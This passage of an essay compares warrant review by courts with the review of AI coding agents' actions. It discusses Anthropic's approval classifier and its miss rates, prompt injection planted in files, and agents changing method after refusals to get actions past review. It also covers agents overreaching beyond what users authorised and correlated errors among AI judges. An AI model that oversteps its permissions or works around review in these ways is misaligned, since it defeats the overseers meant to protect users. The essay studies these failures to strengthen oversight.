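A reviewer can often use an agent's reasons without having to believe them. In *Franks* the U.S. Supreme Court repeated the rule that an affidavit must set out particular facts so that the magistrate can evaluate them independently. A reviewer can similarly treat the agent's reasons as a list of things to check. If the agent says that the cluster shows only one job under the user's name, the reviewer can query the cluster. This takes more work than reading the agent's statement, but much less than searching every record.

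The agent still chooses which records to cite, and it may cite only those that support its request. After the Page case, Horowitz recommended changing the FBI's request form so that investigators would have to report any information that tends to disprove their case or bears on an informant's reliability. An agent's request could include a similar field for any evidence it found against the action. An entry such as "a colleague edited this branch last week" deserves attention because it makes approval less likely. An empty field proves little because the agent may not have looked. The reviewer should therefore also check a few standard records that the agent did not choose.

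Some reasons can't be checked against a record. Suppose the payroll agent prefers one repair to another because it seems less likely to damage old payslips. No outside source can sign a statement confirming this, and a reviewer who sees only the command can't judge it. The reviewer has to read the agent's argument, but can also ask for a prediction, such as that last month's payslips will come out unchanged, and then check it by running the repair on a copy.

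## Who may review: what independence requires

A reviewer who checks an agent's claims against the records may still be the wrong one to decide, for example because he badly wants the job finished. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Johnson v. United States* (1948), officers outside a hotel room smelled burning opium. They entered without a warrant, not knowing who was inside, and arrested the only occupant. They were right about the opium, and Justice Jackson did not fault their reasoning, but he argued that if good evidence excused officers from going to a magistrate, the warrant requirement would mean nothing and people's homes would be only as secure as the police chose to make them.

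Jackson's argument also applies to an agent, even though an agent has no career to advance, because developers train it to complete tasks and nearly everything in its prompt concerns its current task.

### How reviewers lose their neutrality

In *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court disqualified police and prosecutors from reviewing their own investigations, however fair-minded they are. The case began in 1964, when New Hampshire's attorney general took personal charge of the police investigation into the murder of a fourteen-year-old girl. He and the officers agreed that they had enough evidence against Edward Coolidge, and the police chief applied for a warrant to search Coolidge's car. The attorney general signed it himself, because state law let him act as a justice of the peace. The state argued that he had in fact been neutral and that any magistrate would have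 signed, but the Court declined to examine how fair he had been. Under its rule, courts don't have to guess at a reviewer's state of mind, and a similar rule for agents would spare users from having to work out whether an agent assessed its own plan fairly.

Money can also compromise a reviewer. In *Connally v. Georgia* (1977), a justice of the peace received $5 for issuing a search warrant and would have received nothing for refusing. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this gave him "a direct, personal, substantial, pecuniary interest" in the decision. An approval classifier can acquire a similar bias if its developer tunes it mainly to avoid interrupting users' jobs, since every approval then counts as a success. To prevent this, the developer also has to penalize wrong approvals.

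A reviewer can also start out neutral and lose that neutrality by joining in the work. In *Lo-Ji Sales v. New York* (1979), a town justice signed a warrant for copies of two films at an adult bookshop and went there with the police. He spent hours deciding what else they could take, and they added those items to the warrant afterwards. The Supreme Court held that he had become part of the search party. Similarly, an AI model that helped an agent plan a clean-up, or a user who has just spent an hour planning it, is badly placed to approve the deletion. A reviewer can explain a refusal and stay neutral, but if it drafts the next attempt, someone else should review that draft.

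A reviewer must be competent as well as neutral. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed court clerks who were not lawyers to issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances. The clerks worked under judges, not the police, and could tell whether someone had probably broken a city rule. They might not have been able to assess the evidence for a complicated fraud. Similarly, a user may be able to tell whether a branch is his but not whether a command will lock customers out of a database.

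### Britain's double lock

Britain requires two approvals for its most intrusive surveillance, an arrangement known as the double lock. Before the authorities can intercept someone's calls, a minister must normally decide to issue a warrant, and a judicial commissioner, who is a serving or retired senior judge, must approve that decision. In urgent cases the judge's approval can come afterwards.

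Under the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the commissioner reviews the minister's conclusions that the warrant is necessary and proportionate. The commissioner applies the principles of judicial review, checking whether the minister's decision was lawful and reasonable instead of making it afresh. The Act also requires the commissioner to review the decision carefully enough to protect privacy. A commissioner who refuses must give written reasons, and the minister may then ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who heads the system, to decide. This lets a mistaken refusal be corrected without letting ministers try one judge after another.

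Judicial commissioners rarely refuse warrants. According to the *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), they refused one of the 3,059 warrants they considered for targeted interception in 2024 and eight of the 3,036 for targeted equipment interference, which means hacking particular devices. Together, that is about one refusal in 680. Across all powers, they refused 13 applications. They asked for more information in another 93 cases, and most of those applicants won approval after supplying it or revising the application.

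IPCO's *Publication of Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s 2023 Annual Report* attributed that year's few refusals to careful applications and rigorous commissioners. That may be right, because officials who expect a judge to read their applications have a reason to prepare them well. But inattentive commissioners would also refuse very little, and *Unwarranted Warrants?* found signs that judges in Utah had approved many warrants without reading them carefully or in full. The 93 requests for information are better evidence of scrutiny than the refusal rate, since a commissioner has to read an application to notice what is missing.

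The commissioners are not fully independent of the government. The Home Secretary, who issues many of the warrants, also sets the office's budget, which fell by about 4% to £15.31 million for 2025/26. This is a milder conflict than Georgia's $5 fee because the money doesn't depend on how a commissioner decides any one case. The office also relies on public authorities for information. In 2023 the Foreign Secretary denied the Commissioner access to some documents, the first time any public authority had done so. The Commissioner challenged the decision and got the documents in September 2024.

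### Interest, information and error

These cases involve different kinds of independence. A reviewer has independence of interest if they gain nothing by approving the action. The Georgia justice lacked this because approving brought a gain. A reviewer has independence of information if they can learn the relevant facts without relying on whoever wants to act. The Commissioner lacked this in 2023, although he had no stake in the matter. A reviewer has independence of error if they tend not to be wrong about the same cases as the agent. Lawyers have paid less attention to this third kind, perhaps because any two people differ a good deal, but two copies of an AI model may hardly differ at all.

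Suppose an agent wants to delete branches from the shared server.

| Reviewer | Interest | Information | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Weak, because he wants the list tidied | Knows what he meant, but often gets the facts from the agent | Good, unless the agent's wording misleads him |
| A colleague | Usually good | Good, if they know who uses the branches | Good, with the same exception |
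| The agent itself | None | None | None |
| A second copy of the same model | Better, because it has no half-finished job | Good only if it checks the records itself | Weak |
| A different model | Better, for the same reason | Good only if it checks the records itself | Better, but far from complete |

The user's interest in the result doesn't disqualify him as a reviewer when the files are his own, but it is a problem on the shared server, where a colleague may bear the loss. Only the user can say what he meant by "clean up", so his approval may still be necessary, but a colleague who owns one of the branches may have to agree too. A colleague who reports to the user is less independent than one who doesn't.

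Rereading its own plan takes an agent little effort and may reveal a mistake, but it is no substitute for independent review. In *Coolidge*, the Court reasoned that police and prosecutors cannot be expected to stay neutral about their own investigations, and the same applies to an agent judging its own plan.

A second copy of the model starts with an empty prompt, so it hasn't spent an hour on the clean-up or written anything it would have to contradict. But it has had the same training, and if that training led the agent to read "old branches" too broadly, the copy probably will too. Kaddour and colleagues found that second copies of this kind gave overconfident estimates of finished work.

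The kind of independence a reviewer most needs depends on what is likely to go wrong. If an attacker has planted a command in a file, a reviewer that reads the file may obey the command too, so the main protection is to give the reviewer separate information. Separate information helps less when an agent misreads a vague request, because a reviewer with the same habits can misread the user's original words just as easily.

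### How an approval classifier works

In the version Anthropic described in March 2026, Claude Code's approval classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most actions never reached it: the agent could read and search files without review, and could also edit files inside the project folder, where the user could inspect and reverse the changes. The classifier reviewed most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside that folder, unless a narrow allow rule covered them.

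1. A fast filter receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, without the agent's arguments. It gives a one-word verdict with no reasoning, under an instruction to block if in doubt. If it allows the action, the action goes ahead.
2. If the filter objects, the same model gets the same material again, but with an instruction to reason carefully before deciding. It compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as disabling logs or changing the agent's own permissions. Then it considers the exceptions and what the user authorised.
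3. If the careful check also objects, the system blocks the action and gives the agent the reason, so that it can look for a safer way. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is present, it ends the session.

Anthropic measured the false positive rate, the share of harmless actions that such a system blocks, on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured the false negative rate, the share of dangerous actions that the system allows, on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far and on 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data to outsiders.

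| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions allowed | Artificial data leaks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter and careful check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

In the 10,000 calls, the filter flagged about 850 harmless ones, and the careful check cleared about 810 of them. This spares users many interruptions, but the check also cleared about one in nine of the overreaching actions that the filter had flagged.

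Anthropic's system blocks an action only if both the filter and the careful check object, so adding the careful check can only let more actions through. Under Britain's double lock, by contrast, a warrant needs both approvals, so adding the judge can only stop more warrants. Anthropic's arrangement makes sense for ordinary programming, where a needless block is a nuisance and most mistakes can be repaired. For deletions on a shared server, a company could reasonably send everything the filter flags to a person instead.

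The 17% comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so they don't include oversteps that nobody noticed. Anthropic considers the classifier a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step backwards for those who carefully review each action. It doesn't recommend the classifier as a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

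The classifier's interests are fairly independent because it has no task to finish, though the company that built it gains if users are interrupted less. Its information is also independent in one important respect, because it never receives the files and web pages in which an attacker might plant a command. A separate program scans what the agent reads and adds a warning to anything that looks like a planted command. To succeed, an attacker has to get past that program, take control of the agent, and make it request something that still looks acceptable given the user's own words.

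The weak point is that the agent and the classifier may make the same errors, because both are Claude models. The filter and the careful check also use the same model and the same material, so the careful check isn't a second opinion in the usual sense.

Repeated attempts are another risk. If each try at a forbidden action had an independent 17% chance of passing review, an agent that made up to three tries would succeed about 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower for identical requests, because they should get similar answers, but an agent may change its method after each refusal. The limit of three consecutive refusals therefore serves some of the same purpose as Britain's rule that sends a refused warrant to one senior judge.

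### When two reviewers make the same mistakes

Adding a reviewer helps much less if both reviewers miss the same things. Suppose agents propose 1,000 wrongful deletions, and each of two reviewers misses 10% of them. An agent may go ahead only if both approve. The first reviewer misses 100. If the second reviewer's errors are independent, the second reviewer misses 10% of those 100, so 10 deletions go ahead. If the second reviewer repeats 60% of the first's misses, 60 go ahead.

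Testing each reviewer alone would not reveal the difference. In the bad case, the second reviewer misses 60 of the 100 deletions that the first one missed and 40 of the 900 that the first one caught, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. To find the overlap, a developer has to give both reviewers the same cases and count the wrongful actions that both approve.

The overlap can decide whether review is worth having. In the earlier branch example, a correct deletion was worth 1, a wrongful one cost 200, and asking cost 0.5. That calculation assumed a reviewer who never made a mistake. If reviewers approve every correct deletion but miss a share m of the wrongful ones, the expected value of asking is

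pB − c − (1 − p)mH.

If the second reviewer adds no cost, this comes to 0.4 − 20m for an agent whose deletions are right 90% of the time.

| Who reviews | Wrongful deletions missed | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 10% | −1.6 |
| Two, with 60% of misses repeated | 6% | −0.8 |
| Two, with independent errors | 1% | +0.2 |

Doing nothing is worth zero, so the agent should seek approval only in the last case. In the other two, it should leave the branches alone or first make a backup to reduce the harm from a mistake.

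Research suggests that different AI models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If a question has three wrong options, two models picking among them at random would match only a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers.

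That 60% measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the 60% in the worked example is how often one reviewer is wrong when the other is. Two reviewers that can only approve or refuse always give the same answer when both are wrong, so the first measure would be 100% for them. The yes-or-no forecasts in Kaddour and colleagues' tests are a closer comparison, and models from three companies were often unanimous and wrong on those.

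Models also seem to favour work that resembles their own. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured how much models' mistakes overlapped beyond chance. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The overlap also grew as models became more capable. If the same bias affects decisions about permissions, a reviewer may find an agent's plan reasonable because the reviewer would have made the same plan.

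None of this research measured how often AI reviewers jointly approve an action that exceeds a user's permission. Those decisions differ from exam questions and coding tasks, and newer models may behave differently. The findings are a good reason not to assume the 1% figure, but they don't show that the 6% figure is correct.

Besides using different models, a system can make its reviewers' errors less alike by having them answer different questions from different evidence. One model could compare the command with the user's words while a simple program checks the server's records and blocks the deletion of any branch with a colleague's work on it. The program can be wrong if the records are wrong, but it won't misread "clean up" as a model might, because it never reads the request.

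### When an outsider knows too little

One objection to independent review is that it could make decisions worse, because the people who know most about an action are usually the ones involved in it. A programmer who has worked on a payroll system for years understands what a repair will do, but a neutral reviewer from another department may not. That reviewer may block a sound repair out of caution or approve a bad one because it looks technical.

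A neutral reviewer can still be well informed. An affidavit gives the magistrate the facts that the officer knows. Britain's commissioners can ask applicants for more information, and a panel of technical experts explains new technology to them and takes part in inspections. Anthropic's classifier by default treats only the repository in which the agent is working as trusted, so it might treat a routine upload to the company's own storage as a leak. Users can therefore specify which servers and services belong to their company. The agent must not be able to edit this information, or it could expand its own permissions.

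Extra technical knowledge would not have prevented many of the classifier's misses either, because it usually misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. Someone who has never seen the program can often tell by reading the request. For an action on a branch, a reviewer may need to know only whether the user named that branch and whether anyone else has worked on it.

The objection is stronger when the danger is hard to understand. Judging whether a database repair will corrupt old payslips takes expertise, and the only person with enough of it may have helped to design the repair. In that case it is better to divide the decision than to rely only on a biased expert or a neutral person who lacks the expertise. The expert can confirm that the repair is technically sound, while someone outside the project checks that the payroll department has agreed to it and that the old data can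 be restored.

A small company may have no competent reviewer who took no part in the work, or may be unable to reach one at three in the morning in time for an urgent repair. A second model can then at least look for an overlooked dependency or a missing backup. It should be able to read the system's own records and be told to look for reasons against the repair, and its approval should count for less than an independent person's.

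## Rubber-stamp approval: how it arises and what reduces it

Rubber-stamp approval is approval given without a check that could have led to a refusal. Even a neutral, competent and well-informed reviewer may approve requests without reading them. Outsiders can rarely recognise this from the decisions alone. Britain's judicial commissioners, for example, refuse few requests, but that doesn't show whether they check them properly.

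### What an approval rate can't show

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission prompts, the messages in which an agent asks its user to approve one action. Nobody can judge a reviewer from this rate without knowing how many of the requests were bad. If 30 prompts in every 1,000 deserve a refusal, a user who reads them all and refuses those 30 approves 97%, but so does a user who refuses 30 at random and stops only about one of the bad ones. If just five in 1,000 were bad, a user with a 97% approval rate would be refusing at least 25 sound requests.

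Reading times are more informative, since someone who spends ten seconds on a five-page request can't have read it. Comparing reviewers who handle similar requests also helps. If one refuses a fifth of them and another refuses none, at least one is making many mistakes. The most direct test is to plant bad requests among the real ones and count how many of them reviewers refuse, provided that approving one does no damage.

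### Three minutes for a search warrant

Police in Utah apply for most search warrants through an electronic system that records when a judge opens an application and when the judge decides it. *Unwarranted Warrants?* analysed 33,465 applications from March 2017 to January 2020, which nearly 120 judges reviewed. Half of the reviews took about three minutes or less, and one in ten took no more than a minute. These times are upper limits, because they include interruptions and the clicks needed to issue the warrant.

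The median affidavit behind an approved warrant had 979 words, which an average adult needs about four minutes to read. Judges may read faster, and they can skip standard passages such as the officer's account of his own training. But in 1,863 warrants approved within a minute, excluding drink-driving cases and resubmissions, the median affidavit contained 438 words of facts and the median review lasted 43 seconds. A judge who read only the facts would have had to read about 600 words a minute, with no time left to think. One judge approved a no-knock night-time raid in 46 seconds, on an affidavit of nearly 2,700 words.

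Longer affidavits did not reliably get longer reviews. The correlation between length and review time was 0.069, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Miguel de Figueiredo, one of the researchers, said in UConn Today's *UConn Study of Warrant Reviews Exposes Need for Reform* that this suggests "a perfunctory reading". The correlation is a little weaker as evidence than that, because a few reviews that lasted for hours can hide a relationship in the rest. When the researchers adjusted for other differences between cases, each extra 600 words was associated with about one more minute of review. Length did matter, but 600 words a minute is more than twice the ordinary reading speed.

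Judges took a median of almost seven minutes to refuse and under three to approve. In theory a refusal could be quicker, since a judge can stop reading once an essential element is missing. The researchers infer that judges expect to approve and slow down only when something looks wrong. Refusals may also take longer because judges have to enter a reason for them.

Judges approved nearly all the applications in the end, but the exact share depends on how one counts those that officers withdrew.

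| Applications counted | Approved on first submission | Approved in the end |
|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9% | 97.0% |
| All except those that ended in withdrawal | 91% | 98.1% |
| Only first submissions that a judge decided | 93.6% | Not applicable |

Judges refused 6.2% of first submissions, and officers withdrew another 3.9%. Some officers probably withdrew because they expected a refusal, so the refusal rate alone may make the judges look more lenient than they were.

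Some judges approved almost every application, while others approved less than 80%. Within one district, the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. Judges did not receive applications at random, but over three years those in the same district should have seen a similar mix. Most judges refused at least 4 or 5%, so a judge who refused none was probably approving some bad applications. Several police officers told the researchers that they often waited to submit an application until a judge they preferred was on duty. A company whose agents can choose among several reviewers should expect the same problem, particularly if it rewards the agents for finishing quickly.

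The researchers also closely read a random sample of 231 approved warrants. Most were justified, as they had expected, but several rested on very thin grounds. In one case, police had stopped a car and found a stolen gun under the passenger's seat. The judge let them take DNA from two suspects, although the affidavit gave no clear reason for needing it. Other warrants lacked an address or were hard to understand, often because the judge had apparently reused the officer's wording.

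*Unwarranted Warrants?* concludes that Utah's judges do not simply rubber-stamp warrant applications. They refuse some and probably stop the worst ones, but reviews this short are bound to miss subtler faults. This seems a fair reading of the data, although the researchers had no independent standard for how long a review should take or how many applications deserved refusal. They also couldn't read the refused applications, because the state had not kept them.

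The Utah judiciary disagrees. It told KSL NewsRadio (*Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions*, 2026) that it had pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication, and that its own figures show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. The judiciary may be right about some errors, but its average doesn't contradict the three-minute median, because a few very long reviews can raise an average while barely changing the median. The researchers' own average was about nine minutes, after they removed 17 extreme cases. Earlier Utah figures in Utah Public Radio's *Data* show the same pattern. The average was about eight minutes, but more than half of the approved warrants got less than three.

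### A surveillance court that approved every final application

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approved all four applications to monitor Carter Page, is a good example of how misleading an approval rate can be. In 2025, the government filed 250 final applications that included electronic surveillance, and the court approved all of them and modified eight (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026).

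However, the government normally has to submit a proposed version at least a week before it seeks a decision. The court received 257 proposals that year for electronic surveillance, physical searches or both. It granted 157 as proposed, modified 82, denied 15 in part and denied three in full. This count includes proposals that the government dropped after learning the court would not approve them. The court therefore approved 100% of applications by one count, but by this count it granted only 61% of proposals without changes.

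The changes can matter to the person under surveillance. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts a change as a modification if, for example, the court shortens the surveillance, alters the description of the target or requires the government to report back. Walton (2013), the court's presiding judge, told Congress that 24.4% of matters over three months had changed in substance because of the court's questions or actions. He acknowledged that it can take judgment to decide whether a change is substantive and whether the court caused it.

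These figures are good evidence that someone reads the applications, but weaker evidence that the court notices what is missing from them, as the Page case showed. A reviewer may carefully edit the terms of a request and still accept a false account of the grounds for it.

### One dangerous command among the prompts

Anthropic tested reviewers' attention directly in an experiment it published in August 2026. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, whether or not the tester approved.

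Only 143 of 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. Anthropic's approval classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers blocked about 17% of commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate did not fall.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and they may have known too little about the project to recognise an unusual command. A programmer working on his own database would probably refuse more often. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. But the measured gap is so large that the classifier would still be ahead on commands of this kind even if the real gap were much smaller.

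### Why reviewers stop reading

The drop in refusals is consistent with approval fatigue, a loss of attention as requests pile up. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the drop. Fatigue can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early.

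Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine proposes without checking it or despite signs that it is wrong, probably explains some of those early approvals. Other testers may have read the command and not understood it. The experiment can't separate these two causes, although they call for different remedies. A reminder to pay attention may help testers who trust the agent too much, but not those who don't know what the command does.

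Approving prompts without reading them can also be a reasonable response to a badly designed system. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds. A user would have to read for more than five and a half hours, on average, to find one dangerous prompt. If he approves without reading, nothing bad happens the other 999 times, and he learns that approval is safe. Refusing interrupts his work at once, whereas a mistaken approval may cause trouble only later, and perhaps for someone else.

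Reviewers also have other work. Utah's judges were usually on call for arrest warrants, protective orders and bail decisions in the same week as search warrants. Warrant applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in January 2020, and the researchers suspect this was partly because the electronic system made applying easier. An agent can ask for permission with even less effort than a police officer, so a company that makes its agents ask more often may end up with less careful review.

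Some users give up reviewing altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point switched off all permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

### When asking is worse than doing nothing

An inattentive reviewer changes the earlier calculation about the branches. There, a right deletion was worth 1, a wrong one was worth −200, and asking subtracted 0.5. With a perfect reviewer, asking was best when the agent was between 50% and 99.75% confident that the deletion was right.

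Now suppose that the reviewer approves every right deletion but also 86.4% of the wrong ones, as the testers did with the dangerous command. If p is the probability that the deletion is right, the expected value of asking is

p − 0.5 − 0.864 × 200 × (1 − p), or p − 0.5 − 172.8(1 − p).

| Probability that the deletion is right | Act alone | Ask this reviewer | Refrain | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
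| 0.9 | −19.1 | −16.9 | 0 | Refrain |
| 0.98 | −3.02 | −2.98 | 0 | Refrain |
| 0.996 | 0.196 | −0.195 | 0 | Act alone |
| 0.999 | 0.799 | 0.326 | 0 | Act alone |

Asking this reviewer is better than acting alone only if p is below about 0.982, and better than refraining only if p is above about 0.997. No value of p meets both conditions, so asking is never the best choice. The agent should refrain if p is below about 0.995 and act alone if it is above, just as it would without a reviewer.

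The agent can do even worse if it doesn't know how careless the reviewer is. At 90% confidence, an agent without a reviewer would leave the branches alone and lose nothing. An agent that relied on this reviewer would ask, usually get a yes, and lose about 17 units on average. A company can make the same mistake if it gives its agents more power because "a human approves everything".

With these costs, asking can be the best choice only if the reviewer stops at least slightly more than half of the wrong deletions. The testers stopped far fewer. If a reviewer stopped 89%, as the classifier did, and approved every correct deletion, asking would be the best choice when the agent's confidence was between about 97.8% and 99.7%.

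The result depends partly on the penalty assigned to asking. Someone who clicks without reading loses less time than someone who reads, so 0.5 may be too high. If the penalty were 0.05, asking would be best only between about 99.45% and 99.82%. The testers' miss rate might not apply to branches either. A user may miss fewer wrong deletions if he knows which branches are his, or more because a wrong deletion would look more ordinary than the command in the experiment.

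### What European law asks of a human reviewer

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions about them that rest solely on automated processing and have legal effects or affect them significantly (Verfassungsblog, 2023). The law allows exceptions, for example where the person has explicitly consented. A company might hope to avoid the rule by having someone formally take the final decision.

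The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a similar arrangement in *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that estimate how likely people are to repay their debts, and banks use these scores when deciding on loans. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA could say it had only supplied information. In a passage that Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes, the CJEU reasoned that counting only the refusal would risk circumvention of Article 22 and leave a gap in legal protection.

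The court thus considered how much the score influenced decisions in practice, as well as who formally made them. A high approval rate still proves little about the quality of review, since the bank may have followed low scores because they were accurate. But the court was deciding whether the score in effect determined the outcome. The judgment leaves open how often a bank must depart from the scores before it no longer "draws strongly" on them.

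The ruling could matter to a bank whose agent proposes closing accounts. Losing an account can affect a customer significantly. If an employee approved nearly every proposal within seconds, the bank would have a weak argument that a person had made the decisions. Deleting a software branch, by contrast, would normally not count as a decision about an individual.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop it from running. The Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their use, for example in hiring or education, so an ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside the article.

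These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

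Article 14 requires that a reviewer be able to intervene, but it sets no minimum for how many bad outputs the reviewer must catch. Being able to stop the system is useless if the reviewer never looks at its outputs, and records may not reveal that failure. A model essay in ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* points out that a log with the approver's name, but not the time between the request and the approval, can prove that a person approved but not how long they looked. Utah's system recorded when each request and approval happened, which researchers needed to measure how quickly judges decided.

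### Remedies and how well they work

The simplest remedy is to ask people to make fewer and larger decisions. An agent can ask only about consequential actions and put related ones in a single request. People rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of single prompts, which is encouraging, but Anthropic's experiment planted its dangerous command in a prompt, so it can't show whether people would catch one in a plan. Busy reviewers may also miss a dangerous step in a long plan, since the Utah figures suggest that they skim long documents. The request should therefore list the steps that are hard to undo first and keep the rest short.

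Showing people fewer prompts is unlikely to be enough. If it only kept them as attentive as the testers were early in a session, reviewers would stop about 17% of dangerous commands, far below the 50% needed to make asking worthwhile in the branch example.

Planted tests are the best way to tell whether a particular reviewer is paying attention. Out of 20 planted requests, a reviewer like the testers would refuse about three, while one worth asking would refuse ten or more. It is less certain that the tests make reviewers more careful. *Unwarranted Warrants?* cites research, much of it on taxpayers, in which the prospect of an outside check increased people's effort. It also proposes random audits in which a second judge reviews everything a colleague decides in an hour, but nobody has tried this on Utah's warrants.

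They also suggest giving judges their own figures, because they suspect that nearly all judges overestimate how long they spend. A company could do the same for people who approve its agents' actions, and show them afterwards which planted requests they let through. The planted requests should be harmless if approved. They would also have to look like real ones, or reviewers would learn to recognise them and go on approving everything else.

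The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that some groups in Utah wanted to require judges to explain each approval in writing, which would make approving less convenient. However, judges who reuse an officer's wording for the warrant might also reuse it for their reasons, and an agent could easily draft its user's reasons. A forced delay has a similar weakness, because the reviewer can do something else until the time is up. Asking for a detail that only someone who had read the request would know, such as the name of the branch that holds a colleague's work, might work better, but this too would need testing.

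The evidence for specialist reviewers is somewhat better. Walton described how a staff lawyer at the surveillance court examines each proposal, often telephones the government with questions, and writes an analysis of the proposal's weaknesses for the judge. This process probably contributes to the many changes the court makes, though nobody has compared it with review by a judge alone. In Utah, judges with law degrees were less likely to approve applications than the few without one, after the researchers allowed for other differences. Neither finding proves that the specialists made better decisions. Specialist review also takes time and money, so a company might reserve it for actions such as changes to its customer database. A private user will rarely have a specialist reviewer.

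Specialists, like other reviewers, hear only from the applicant, and an opposing voice could help with that. The surveillance court can appoint outside lawyers, known as amici curiae, to assist it. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts reports seven appointments in 2024, when the court received 352 applications. The law provides for amici mainly where an application raises a new or significant legal question or where the government seeks approval for a broad surveillance programme. Amici are therefore unlikely to catch a misleading fact in a routine case, and we can't judge from their record how well regular opponents would do.

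A second AI model could easily argue against every consequential request, though it might come to doubt sound requests too, as one of the bug-hunting models did in the tests by Kaddour and colleagues. If it objected to everything, users would soon click its objections away as they do other messages. Each objection should have to name a specific fact that the reviewer can check, such as a colleague's recent edit.

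Automated screening is the best supported of these remedies, though most of the evidence comes from a company that sells it. Besides the experiment, Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. This difference is in the same direction as the experiment's result, but the classifier may not have caused all of it, because users had chosen their own settings, an AI model graded the harm, and flagged sessions are not typical.

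How much human review adds after the screening depends on which requests people see. In the experiment, requiring a tester's approval for everything the classifier allowed would have stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16.

It makes more sense to ask people only about the actions the classifier blocks. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 50 are dangerous. If the classifier blocks 89% of the dangerous actions and 0.4% of the harmless ones (its rate for harmless actions in an earlier test), it blocks about 45 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. The user then has about 85 requests to consider, more than half of them dangerous. He has much better reason to read these than 10,000 requests of which one in 200 is dangerous. However, five or six dangerous actions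 go ahead without anyone seeing them.

This arrangement fails if the user can overrule a block as casually as he approves an ordinary prompt. Testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier would have blocked. They didn't know that it would have blocked them, and people who did might well be more careful, so the prompt should give the reason for the block. The worst actions should require more than a click. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve some of them, such as sending secrets to outsiders, so a user who wants to take one has to leave the automatic mode or run the command himself.

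Anthropic's advice that people should review high-stakes changes themselves can still make sense even though people did badly in the experiment, because someone who knows the system and checks one important change is in a better position than a paid tester looking at a fiftieth prompt. The size of this advantage is unknown, but a company that relies on such a person could measure it by planting a few bad changes.

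## Acting without prior approval, and answering for it afterwards

Reviewers are sometimes unavailable, and some harms grow while an agent waits for approval. US law lets officers act without a warrant in an emergency, under conditions that mostly suit agents too.

### When officers may act first

Police may enter a home without a warrant in exigent circumstances, such as when a suspect would escape or destroy evidence before a judge could decide. They may also enter to help someone who is hurt or in danger, under a related exception called emergency aid.

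In *Case v. Montana* (2026), the Supreme Court decided how sure police must be before entering a home without a warrant in an emergency. Montana police had entered William Case's home because they believed he meant to kill himself and might already have done so. According to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court sides with Montana police on warrant requirements during emergencies* (2026), Case wanted the Court to require probable cause, while Montana's highest court had required only reasonable suspicion. The justices unanimously rejected both standards. They held that officers need "an objectively reasonable basis for believing" that someone inside is seriously injured or soon will be, and that these officers had one. Police who enter in an emergency may search only as far as they must to give help and stay safe.

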